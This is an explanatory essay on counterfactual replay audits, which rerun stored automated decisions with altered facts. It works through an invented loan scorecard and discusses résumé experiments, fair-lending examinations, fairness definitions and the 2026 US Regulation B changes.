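# Counterfactual replay audits: checking whether AI decisions treat similar cases alike

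## What the audit does, with a worked loan example

A counterfactual replay audit tests whether an automated decision system treats similar people alike. The auditor takes the stored record of a decision the system made about a person, changes one or more facts in it, runs the system again and compares the outcomes. Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a loan, but approves the same application when the auditor changes only her address. The refusal then depended on her address, and the lender has to explain why the address should affect the decision.

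The method works for any decision that software makes from stored inputs, and some of the best evidence comes from hiring, but it fits credit most easily. US law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about fifty years, and Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, note that for most of that time lenders have relied on algorithms to decide who gets credit and on what terms. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated unit that monitored compliance with those laws. Lenders must also give refused applicants reasons, in an adverse action notice, so an auditor can check the outcome against those reasons. The name "counterfactual replay audit" is not yet standard. Few published studies have replayed a real lender's archive, and most of the evidence comes from public datasets or invented applicants.

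### The steps

An audit starts from decision records. Each record contains everything an auditor needs to rerun one decision: the inputs and documents, the model's version and instructions, the responses of any outside tools, the settings and the outcome. Replay means running the system again on that record under stated conditions.

1. Select the records, for instance a random sample of last year's refusals.
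2. Rerun each record unchanged and check that the original result comes back.
3. Copy the record and alter the chosen facts. The copy is the changed case.
4. Run the system on the changed case, with everything else as before.
5. Compare the results. A different final decision is a flip. A difference in the numerical score is a score shift.
6. Investigate why the altered fact mattered, and whether it may properly matter.

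The later steps of the audit mean little without the unchanged rerun. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for replaying the decisions of AI agents, which are programs that gather information and act through software tools. The system first replays a decision unchanged to set a baseline, then tests one declared change against it in each later run. In the paper's invented purchasing case, the change is a budget check that times out where the original check succeeded. Without the baseline, the researchers could not have told the timeout's effect from a fault in the replay itself.

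### A refusal that turns on an address

The example scorecard is an invented loan-scoring rule, much simpler than a real one:

Points = 0.5 × (credit score − 600) − 2 × (debt-to-income percentage − 30) + 0.5 × (months in current job, capped at 24) − 8 if the applicant lives in district A

The lender approves anyone with at least 10 points. The debt-to-income percentage is the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments.

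One applicant has a credit score of 655, an income of $4,000 a month, debt payments of $1,640 a month (41% of income), 14 months in her job and an address in district A. The auditor first reruns her record unchanged and gets the original score back. The auditor then changes only her address, to one outside the district.

| | Original record | Changed case |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score of 655 | +27.5 | +27.5 |
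| Debt-to-income of 41% | −22 | −22 |
| 14 months in job | +7 | +7 |
| Address | −8 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

The score shift is 8 points and the decision flips.

The two measures can give different results for other applicants. Everyone in district A loses the same 8 points, but this only changes the outcome for people whose other points total at least 10 and less than 18. Someone with 25 points from the other items still gets the loan, with 17, while someone with 5 is refused at either address. An auditor who counted only flips would conclude that the district matters only to a few people near the cut-off, even though the rule penalises every resident.

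*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes the closest published method to this one. The method sets all of a candidate's protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again, and records both the shift in score and any flip in the decision. Protected attributes are characteristics such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts decisions, and close proxies are features that carry information about them. The method takes two runs of the system per decision. Barach tried it on two public datasets, one of census incomes and one of criminal risk scores, but not on any employer's archive.

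He also compared the score shift with a cruder signal, the fraction of a candidate's score that came from protected features. On the census data, the fraction was worse than chance at identifying the flipped decisions (0.265, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) because it ignores how close the candidate was to the cut-off. The size of the score shift reached 0.963 on the same scale. The fraction's poor result is the more useful finding, since the 0.963 is less impressive than it looks when the flip and the shift come from the same pair of runs.

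### Three questions that all get called replay

People use the word "replay" for at least three different exercises:

- Does the same case get the same answer again? The auditor changes nothing and looks for repeat variation, the differences between runs of one unchanged record. The example scorecard is plain arithmetic and returns 4.5 every time. A language model reading the same loan file may not be so steady.
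- Does a changed case get a different answer? The system stays fixed and the facts about the applicant vary.
- Would a changed rule have decided the old case differently? The facts stay fixed and the rule varies. If the lender had set the district penalty at 2 points, the applicant would have scored 10.5 and got her loan. At 4 points she would have scored 8.5 and missed it.

A counterfactual replay audit reruns cases, both unchanged and with changes, under the same rule. Testing new rules on old cases is sensible before a lender revises its policy, but it cannot show whether the current rule treats applicants alike.

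This distinction matters because some software vendors sell rule-testing under the name "counterfactual replay", so a buyer could use such a tool without ever rerunning the system that made the decision. Nomotic's *Counterfactual Behavioral Replay* runs the logged actions of an AI agent against different thresholds. The sample report in its documentation covers 847 actions, of which 23 would have received a different verdict. Raucle's *What Would Have Happened?* (2026) describes a product that passes old prompts through a stricter version of a security filter. Raucle's engineers say they replay the filter's decisions and not the language model's, because calling the model again could produce a different result.

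### From a flip to a finding

A flip is an observation. To get from there to the conclusion that the system was inconsistent, an auditor needs four premises:

1. The record is complete: it holds everything that affected the original decision.
2. The rerun uses the same system that made the original decision.
3. The auditor changed only irrelevant facts, so that the original applicant and the altered one are relevantly similar, meaning alike in every respect that may properly affect the decision.
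4. The difference between the results exceeds repeat variation.

If all four premises are true, the system was inconsistent, because it gave different answers to two applicants who did not differ in any way that could justify it. A lender that disputes this conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises, any of which could be false.

The records that an audit relies on may be incomplete. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm under inquiry that can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record linking the input, the system's output and any human review. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored public logs of AI agents, and sample logs bundled with software, against the preconditions for a counterfactual replay, and none met them. Those logs come from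 safety testing, not lending, so they are weak evidence of how well banks keep files, but they suggest that nobody should assume a record is complete. Gaps can also mislead without warning. When Pang and colleagues planted 40 tool failures that the record did not capture, a detector that used only the record's structure classed all 40 as harmless.

It is hard to guarantee that the system is unchanged when another company hosts the model, since that company may alter it at any time. The documentation for *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording the runs of AI agents, states, "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." In the scorecard example, an auditor could detect a change by comparing scores as well as outcomes. Suppose the lender quietly cut the district penalty from 8 points to 4 after refusing the applicant. Her unchanged record would now score 8.5 instead of 4.5. Both scores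 are below 10, so she would still be refused, and a check of the outcome alone would miss the change.

The replay shows that the address decided the case, but whether the address is irrelevant is not a technical question. The lender might reply that district A stands in for something it can legitimately consider, such as local job losses. But the penalty could also be what US regulators call redlining, which is giving people unequal access to credit because of the race, national origin or other protected characteristic of those who live in an area. The two runs don't show whether it is, so the auditor has to find out who lives in the district and how the penalty got into the scorecard.

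The scorecard in the worked example always gives identical files the same score, so the whole 8-point change must come from the address. If a system might approve a file on Monday and refuse the identical file on Tuesday, a single changed decision is only weak evidence that the edited detail caused it.

A missing flip also does not establish consistency, because the applicant may have been too far from the cut-off for the penalty to matter, or the auditor may have altered the wrong facts. Barach concedes that his method misses any proxy that nobody thought to list. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, likewise notes that passing any test of this kind does not certify that a system is fair.

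### Matched résumés

Comparing like with like is a much older idea than replay, and its best-known use is an experiment on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They started from the résumés of real job seekers, replaced the schools and employers, and sorted the results into higher and lower quality. Most advertisements received four résumés, two of each quality. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly chose which résumé carried a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and which carried a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington. They then recorded which résumés led to calls from employers.

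Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience would. Better credentials also helped applicants with White names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for African-American names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés with randomly assigned names, although later accounts, including *Testing discrimination in practice*, often describe pairs that were identical except for the name. Random assignment made the two groups comparable on average across the whole experiment, but not at any one firm. When Bertrand and Mullainathan tabulated the results by advertisement, about 88% of employers had treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Some 8.4%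 had favoured the White names and 3.5% the African-American ones. Any single employer in the 8.4% may have preferred a résumé for its contents rather than for the White name on it. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) acknowledged that bias on average did not show that any particular firm was at fault.

A bigger experiment can detect discrimination at individual companies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, covering up to 125 jobs at each. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The researchers also identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with about one of the 23 expected to be wrongly identified. Even with roughly 770 applications per company, they could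 not show that any particular applicant was rejected because of their name.

### Comparing refused and approved loan files

Bank examiners compare real applicants to look for disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and four other US regulators issued jointly, set out the method. The examiner draws one sample of refused applicants from a protected group and one of approved applicants from a comparison group, then discards everyone who was clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, leaving the marginal cases. The agencies say they have found discrimination to be more likely among these cases, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the greater room for discretion in close cases, and to the fact that the outcome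 can depend on how much help the loan officer offers.

For each reason for refusal, the examiner ranks the refused applicants and picks the one who fell short by the least, called the "benchmark" applicant. An approved applicant who looks no better qualified on that point is an "overlap approval", which the lender must explain.

The accuracy of the comparison depends on the adjustments behind it. In the agencies' illustration, a lender approves an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 42%, having counted his short-term overtime as income. It refuses an applicant from a protected group whose ratio is 46% without her overtime. By these figures, he looks like the better risk. If overtime is counted for both, her ratio falls to 41%, so the lender approved the weaker application.

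When a lender uses a scoring system, examiners following the interagency procedures look mainly at overrides, the cases where staff departed from the score. That comparison would miss the woman in district A, because the scorecard worked as designed and nobody overrode its result. Examiners would have to find the penalty another way, such as through the separate review for redlining.

File comparison has so far remained in use despite a large cutback in US enforcement. In 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, but it still examines them for disparate treatment (OCC, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone further. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the 2026 version of the bureau's review procedures drops the paragraph listing the ways courts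 allow people to prove lending discrimination.

### What replay adds, and what it misses

Neither résumé experiments nor file reviews can put the same case to the same person twice. An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, and a loan officer cannot forget an application and judge it afresh. So the researchers compare responses across hundreds of employers, and the examiners search past files for two applicants who happen to be nearly alike.

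With software, the auditor can create the missing comparison, an applicant who differs in only one feature. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) base much of their case for algorithms on this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that reading a complicated algorithm's code will not reveal what it will do, but anyone with access can run it and see how its decision would have changed if some feature of the applicant had been different. A human decision-maker asked the same question will guess or make up an explanation afterwards. The benefit depends on record-keeping, so they want the law to require firms to store every component of the algorithm, including its training data.

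Replay gains this precision by covering less of the process. The résumé experiments tested everything that happened between faxing a résumé and getting a call back, including what people did, while a replay tests only the software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that a hiring manager can ignore the candidates a fair algorithm suggests, and that an audit of inputs and outputs would not detect this. Kleinberg and colleagues answer that a well-kept record at least shows each instance where a human overrode the algorithm. That is true, but some unequal treatment happens before the algorithm has produced a result to override.

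The interagency procedures include such a case. Two couples apply to the same lender, and both credit reports contain a damaging entry. The lender discusses the entry with the non-minority couple, learns that a court has since vacated the judgment against them, and grants the loan. It refuses the minority couple without a conversation. An auditor who replayed the minority couple's file with their race changed would see the same decision, because the damaging entry would still be in the file.

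## Which applicants count as relevantly similar

The woman in district A and the otherwise identical applicant outside it are relevantly similar only if address should not affect the decision, so an auditor needs a principled way to determine whether it should.

### An old principle and Westen's objection

The idea that like cases deserve like treatment goes back to Aristotle. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the idea has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that some rule picks out. But anyone who has that rule can apply it to each person separately, and the instruction to treat like people alike then adds nothing.

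Westen's point that a rule must specify which respects count is hard to dispute, and an auditor needs that rule before learning anything from a replay. His claim that comparison adds nothing once the rule is known fits lending less well. No general rule fixes the debt-to-income percentage at which a US lender must approve a personal loan. One lender may stop at 36% and another at 45%, so there is often no correct answer for an applicant considered alone. But a lender may not set different limits for men and women, and nobody could detect that without comparing applicants. Westen could reply that "do not vary the limit by sex" is itself a rule that specifies the relevant respect, but the auditor needs the list of respects either way.

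### Measuring the distance between two people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the maxim into a condition that an auditor can calculate. It is usually called individual fairness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y for the task at hand, such as judging creditworthiness. M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the difference between the two people's approval probabilities.

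Suppose everyone accepts a measure that places two loan applicants 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lender approves one of them with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. An approval probability of 0.4 would break the condition, because the two probabilities would differ by 0.3 while the applicants are only 0.1 apart.

The condition is awkward to apply because lenders do not normally decide at random. On the example scorecard, an applicant with 10 points always gets the loan and one with 9.5 never does. Their approval probabilities differ by 1, so the scorecard breaks the condition unless the measure treats these near-identical applicants as completely different. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing randomised decisions, and an auditor can avoid it by applying the condition to suitably scaled scores instead of final decisions.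 Meeting the condition does not show that the treatment is good, since a lender that refused everybody would meet it.

Dwork and colleagues call finding the similarity measure d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally d would capture the truth about who resembles whom, but they expect that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) likewise leaves this task to the people who set the policy and warns that it is not simple.

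Even a simple distance formula involves debatable choices. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference between two candidates' years of job experience by the largest difference in the dataset. If the largest difference is 20 years, two candidates who are five years apart have an experience distance of 0.25. If a much more experienced candidate then applies and raises the largest difference to 40 years, the distance between the first two falls to 0.125, although their experience hasn't changed.

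*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it too permissive to define two people as similar when all their non-protected fields match, because a field like a postcode can be highly correlated with ethnicity. Under this definition, the woman in district A is not similar to her double because their addresses differ, so the test does not flag the penalty.

Dwork and colleagues suggest several ways to get a better measure. One is to borrow an existing measure, such as a credit score, though they concede that a credit score looks more like a ranking of quality than a measure of similarity. They also suggest learning distances within each group from data, relying on human judgement to match people across groups, and asking a panel of experts about as few pairs as possible. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites a related proposal by Ilvento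 that uses a human arbiter. But according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), no method that learns the measure from a sample of pairs can guarantee the condition for every pair.

A replay audit does not need a complete measure of the distance between applicants. To test the effect of a surname, people only have to agree that changing it leaves the distance between the two versions of an application at zero, in which case the condition requires the same outcome for both. They may agree on this even if they could never agree on a complete measure.

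### Changing the person instead of the field

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, after allowing for everything else about them that would have changed as a result. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) gives a formal version, which in slightly fuller notation is:

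P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | x, a)

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group, a′ is the other group, and x is everything else on file. Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision the person would have received in the other group. Calculating this decision requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about which facts influence which others. The analyst infers the person's background circumstances from the file, changes A from a to a′, and recalculates every fact that depends on A in the model.

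Suppose a woman who lives outside district A has a credit score of 630, a debt-to-income ratio of 34% and four months in her current job, which she started after a long break to look after a child. Suppose also that, under the causal model, a man with her background would have taken no break and would have at least 24 months in the job.

| | Original record | Sex field edited | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
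| Credit score of 630 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Debt-to-income of 34% | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Months in job | +2 | +2 | +12 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Decision | Refused | Refused | Approved |

Changing the sex field does not change the score, because the scorecard does not use sex. The refusal is unfair by the standard of Kusner and colleagues, but that verdict depends on the assumption about the man's career. He needs only six months in the job to reach 10 points, so a modeller who assumed five months would not find the refusal unfair. Nobody can observe the career she would have had as a man, so the two modellers may have no way to settle their disagreement.

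The standard also treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, including any that bear on repayment. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) lets the modeller mark some causal routes as acceptable, but someone still has to decide which ones, so Westen's problem remains.

The term "counterfactual fairness" also causes confusion. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that the output stays the same when two inputs differ only in the sensitive attribute. That is the field edit in the middle column. A lender's system could meet this definition and still fail the original one badly.

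### Can race change while all else stays fixed?

Some critics think that neither version makes sense for race or sex. Issa Kohler-Hausmann set out the objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended it to causal models of sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). In outline, it goes like this:

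1. A test for the effect of race compares two applicants who differ in race and in nothing else.
2. The comparison makes sense only if race is a separate fact about a person, one that could change while the rest of the person's life stayed as it was.
3. Race is not a separate fact of that kind. It is a social category, made up in part of how a society houses, schools and regards the people it places there.
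4. An auditor who holds those things fixed has therefore removed much of what race is. An auditor who lets them vary is comparing people who differ in many ways.
5. So no pair of applicants can isolate the effect of race.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In an ordinary causal diagram, an arrow from race to neighbourhood means that race comes first and affects neighbourhood. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that some of these arrows describe what the category consists of rather than its effects. Kohler-Hausmann adds that calling a practice discriminatory requires a moral judgement about how the category works in society, which no estimate of a causal effect can replace.

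One reply accepts that race is a composite and tests its parts. Sen and Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), argue that researchers can vary some elements of race, such as a name or a neighbourhood, even though they cannot vary race as a whole. Greiner and Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), instead study what happens when a decision-maker perceives an applicant as belonging to one race or another, and treat whatever came before that perception as background.

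An audit of software can make an even narrower claim. A scoring model receives only a file, and two files can differ only in a name, even if two people who differ only in race cannot exist. The auditor can claim that the system gave this file a lower score when it carried a particular signal, such as a name, without claiming anything about the life the applicant would have led as someone else. This reply seems methodologically sound, but the result covers only the signal the auditor changed. A replay also cannot establish that people read the signal as racial, so someone must already know that they do. The objection is therefore much more serious for counterfactual fairness, which depends on a model of the applicant's alternative life, than for a replay that reports how a system responds to a signal.

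### A specification with three lists

An auditor can answer Westen by writing down which similarities between applicants count before running any tests. Parziale and colleagues take a similar approach to testing language models, specifying a purpose, the model's settings and a pass mark for each test case. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test that an audit needs, those in which the output should stay the same and those in which it should move in a known direction. An audit of lending needs a third category, because lenders have some freedom to choose their own policies.

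| List | Example of an edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect list: changes that must not alter the decision | A different surname | Same decision and same score, apart from repeat variation |
| Directional list: changes that must alter it in a known direction | Monthly debt payments cut from $1,640 to $1,400 | A higher score, and never a switch from approval to refusal |
| Policy list: changes on which reasonable policies differ | Short-term overtime added to income | Whatever the lender's written policy implies, for every applicant |

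The audit treats two applicants as relevantly similar if they differ only in ways on the no-effect list. A system that ignored its inputs and refused everyone would pass every no-effect test, but the directional list would catch it because it would not respond when an applicant's debts fell. On the example scorecard, the cut in debt payments lowers the debt-to-income percentage from 41% to 35% and raises the score of the woman in district A from 4.5 points to 16.5, so the scorecard passes that test.

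A lender must still be consistent on matters in the policy list. In the examiners' overtime example, a lender could reasonably count short-term overtime or leave it out, but it could not count a man's overtime and ignore a woman's.

Regulation B settles many of the entries for US lenders. In it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so those belong on the no-effect list. Immigration status goes on the policy list because a lender may consider it but need not.

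Other entries need more care. A lender may consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the telephone is listed in the applicant's name. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as the most favoured younger group. The matching test checks only that raising an applicant's age from 40 to 65 does not lower the score.

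Three harder facts show how the lists work in practice.

**District of residence.** Residence is not a protected attribute, and the lender says it uses district A as a proxy for local job losses. The address therefore goes on the policy list for now, and the auditor can test the lender's explanation. Suppose a retired applicant lives in district A on a pension from a national fund. Local layoffs would not reduce her income, but a replay would show her losing the same 8 points. The lender would then need a better explanation or a narrower rule. If the auditor found that the lender had chosen the district because of who lives there, the address would move to the no-effect list. Dwork and colleagues classify redlining as a disguised test for group membership.

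**A career gap for childcare** has to be split into two facts. The reason for the gap belongs on the no-effect list, so a break for childcare should score the same as a break of equal length spent travelling. The number of months in the current job belongs on the directional list, since more months should not lower the score. Whether job tenure should count at all, and whether 24 months is the right cap, are matters of policy. Regulation B bars lenders from using assumptions or group statistics about who is likely to have children and lose income as a result, but that wording concerns future interruptions and does not clearly cover past ones. The example scorecard passes the no-effect test because it never receives the reason for the gap, but anyone who has recently returned to work still loses points.

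**Income from benefits.** ECOA protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance. Suppose $1,000 of an applicant's $4,000 monthly income comes from benefits and the software leaves it out. Debt payments of $1,640 then come to about 55% of income instead of 41%. For the applicant in the first worked example, at an address outside district A, the total would fall from 12.5 points to about −15. Relabelling wages as benefits, with the amount and expected duration unchanged, therefore belongs on the no-effect list. Changes to the expected duration belong on the directional list, because a lender may consider how long the applicant will probably remain eligible, and a shorter period should not raise the score. How far ahead the lender looks is a policy choice. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender that does not evaluate every part of an applicant's income for reliability must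 treat any protected income it has not evaluated as reliable.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the 2026 rule

The no-effect list closely matches the law on disparate treatment. If changing an applicant's race changes the score, the system has taken race into account, which Regulation B forbids whether or not the decision flips. Disparate impact concerns neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group more than others. Under the regulation's earlier commentary, such a rule could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. This "effects test" came from employment law, and Regulation B had recognised it since 1977.

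On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test from 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. A replay audit could never catch that practice, because someone who does not apply leaves no decision record.

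ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics, and the bureau's main argument is that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau contrasts ECOA with laws that it accepts do allow effects-based claims, such as the Fair Housing Act. The bureau also argues that fear of liability could deter lenders from policies that would widen access to credit, and could push them towards balancing outcomes by race, which may be unconstitutional. It points out that applicants are still protected against disparate treatment.

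The fullest statement of the critics' case is the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which two fair-lending consultancies and another nonprofit joined. The consultancies say they have already lost work because of the rule, so they have a financial stake in the case. The plaintiffs note that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that the Senate report on ECOA cited *Griggs*. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, and passed neither. The plaintiffs also say that the bureau produced no example of racial balancing from five decades of enforcement. They argue that removing an unjustified barrier helps every borrower who faces it, because approving one creditworthy applicant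 does not require refusing another.

The historical evidence for the critics looks stronger than the textual evidence. In *Griggs*, the words "on the basis of" came from the Court's own explanation, not from the employment statute it was interpreting. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court tied disparate impact to statutes whose text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. Much therefore depends on whether judges think ECOA's text also refers to consequences. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says that no federal appeals court appears to have settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, although the Sixth Circuit assumed that it does in *Golden v. City of Columbus* (2005). Private plaintiffs can still try to bring these claims, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges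 no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Disparate impact still applies outside ECOA. *Inclusive Communities* confirmed that it applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, protection depends largely on state law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In September, Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026) reported that California's legislators had passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement. A scorecard used for personal loans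 could therefore be lawful in one state and open to challenge in another.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the bureau may well win there. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit against the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, which Rouzer (2026) announced for the National Consumer Law Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

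### What a field swap cannot see

Suppose the lender with the example scorecard receives 1,000 applications, half from Black applicants and half from White applicants. Before any district penalty, 70% of each group have enough points for a loan, wherever they live. In each group, 20% have at least 10 points but fewer than 18, so the penalty disqualifies them if they live in district A. The groups differ only in where they live.

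| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Living in district A | 300 | 50 |
| Approved in district A (50%) | 150 | 25 |
| Living elsewhere | 200 | 450 |
| Approved elsewhere (70%) | 140 | 315 |
| Approved overall | 290 of 500 (58%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

An auditor who swapped the race recorded on all 1,000 files would find no flips and no score shifts, because the scorecard does not use race. This result bears on disparate treatment, since it shows that the system does not respond to the race field. Yet Black applicants are ten percentage points less likely to get a loan, and the penalty accounts for the whole gap.

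Swapping addresses does better, because moving the 350 residents of district A elsewhere would flip 70 refusals to approvals, 60 of them for Black applicants. But the auditor has to think of testing the address, and the flips alone do not reveal a disparity. If the district's residents were evenly divided between the two groups, the same 70 decisions would flip, but the approval rates would be equal. Disparate impact depends on how a rule affects each group in a population, so an auditor has to count outcomes by group to find it.

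Even a ten-point gap would not settle the legal question where the effects test still applies, because the lender could argue that the penalty predicts default. Without the penalty, both groups' approval rates would rise to 70% in a rerun of the old files. The rerun would not show whether the extra borrowers would repay, because the lender has no repayment history for the people it refused.

Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking consumers about their race, so many loan files have no race field to change. The auditor then has to edit something that suggests race, such as a name, and estimate each applicant's race before comparing approval rates.

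## Making a changed case that could exist

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model penalises young applicants. The auditor takes the file of a 45-year-old who has spent 15 years in one job, changes the age to 22 and runs the model again. The result is nearly worthless, because the new file describes someone who started the job at age seven.

A changed case is plausible if a real person could have submitted it. Much of the research on plausibility is about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to differ for them to get another decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes plausible cases as those that resemble realistic ones, and notes that researchers often approximate plausibility by how well a case fits the existing data.

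Plausibility is separate from the size of the change. The edit to the 45-year-old's file touched only one field and still produced an impossible person. Plausibility is also separate from whether the applicant could make the change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Middle Eastern PhD student who is denied a US visa to attend a conference. Similar students from other countries may well get visas, so a file with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born.

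| Change to the file | Could the new file exist? | Could the applicant do it? | Is the change small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age cut from 45 to 22, with 15 years in the job | No | No | Yes, one field |
| Different country of birth | Yes | No | Yes, one field |
| Monthly debt payments cut from $1,640 to $1,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New degree, new career and double the salary | Yes | Perhaps, over several years | No |

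Advice on how to get approved has to be something the applicant can act on, but a consistency test can also change facts the applicant can't. For example, an auditor can learn a lot by changing the applicant's birthplace. The fewer facts the auditor changes, the easier it is to tell which one mattered.

### What a model does with an impossible file

Training fits a model to the applicants in its data and does little to constrain how it treats anyone else. Suppose a lender's past applicants include nobody under 25 with at least ten years in one job. Model A approves everyone with at least ten years in one job, while model B also requires them to be 25 or older. The two models agree about every past applicant, so the lender's data give no reason to prefer either. But if the applicant is an impossible 22-year-old with ten years in one job, model A approves and model B refuses.

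An auditor who relied on that file would clear model A and report that model B discriminates by age. The report would be right that model B uses age, but wrong to suggest that any of those applicants had been denied a loan because of it. Barach similarly says of his own hiring audit that a flip shows influence within the model, not causation in the real world.

The evidence that models behave erratically far from their data is mostly indirect. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) say that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the cut-off. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) assumes that models disagree more where data are sparse and builds a method on that assumption.

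*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) used real-world data to compare counterfactual explanations that make the smallest possible change with those that stay close to real cases. The latter remained valid more often when a different model with similar accuracy made the decision, but they required larger changes. Staying close to the data may still not be enough, according to work cited in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). This research concerns explanations, so it supports the worry about implausible files but doesn't show how often they mislead auditors.

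### Editing fields, with and without rules

The least demanding method is to change one field and leave everything else alone, which takes two runs of the system and no extra data. This works well for some facts. For example, people with the same finances live both inside and outside district A, so changing the address gives a believable file.

Changing one attribute and keeping the rest works less well for race, sex and age, which are correlated with other facts in the file. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, points out that segregation links postcode to race. Changing race while keeping the postcode can therefore describe a person who is rarely or never seen in the real population.

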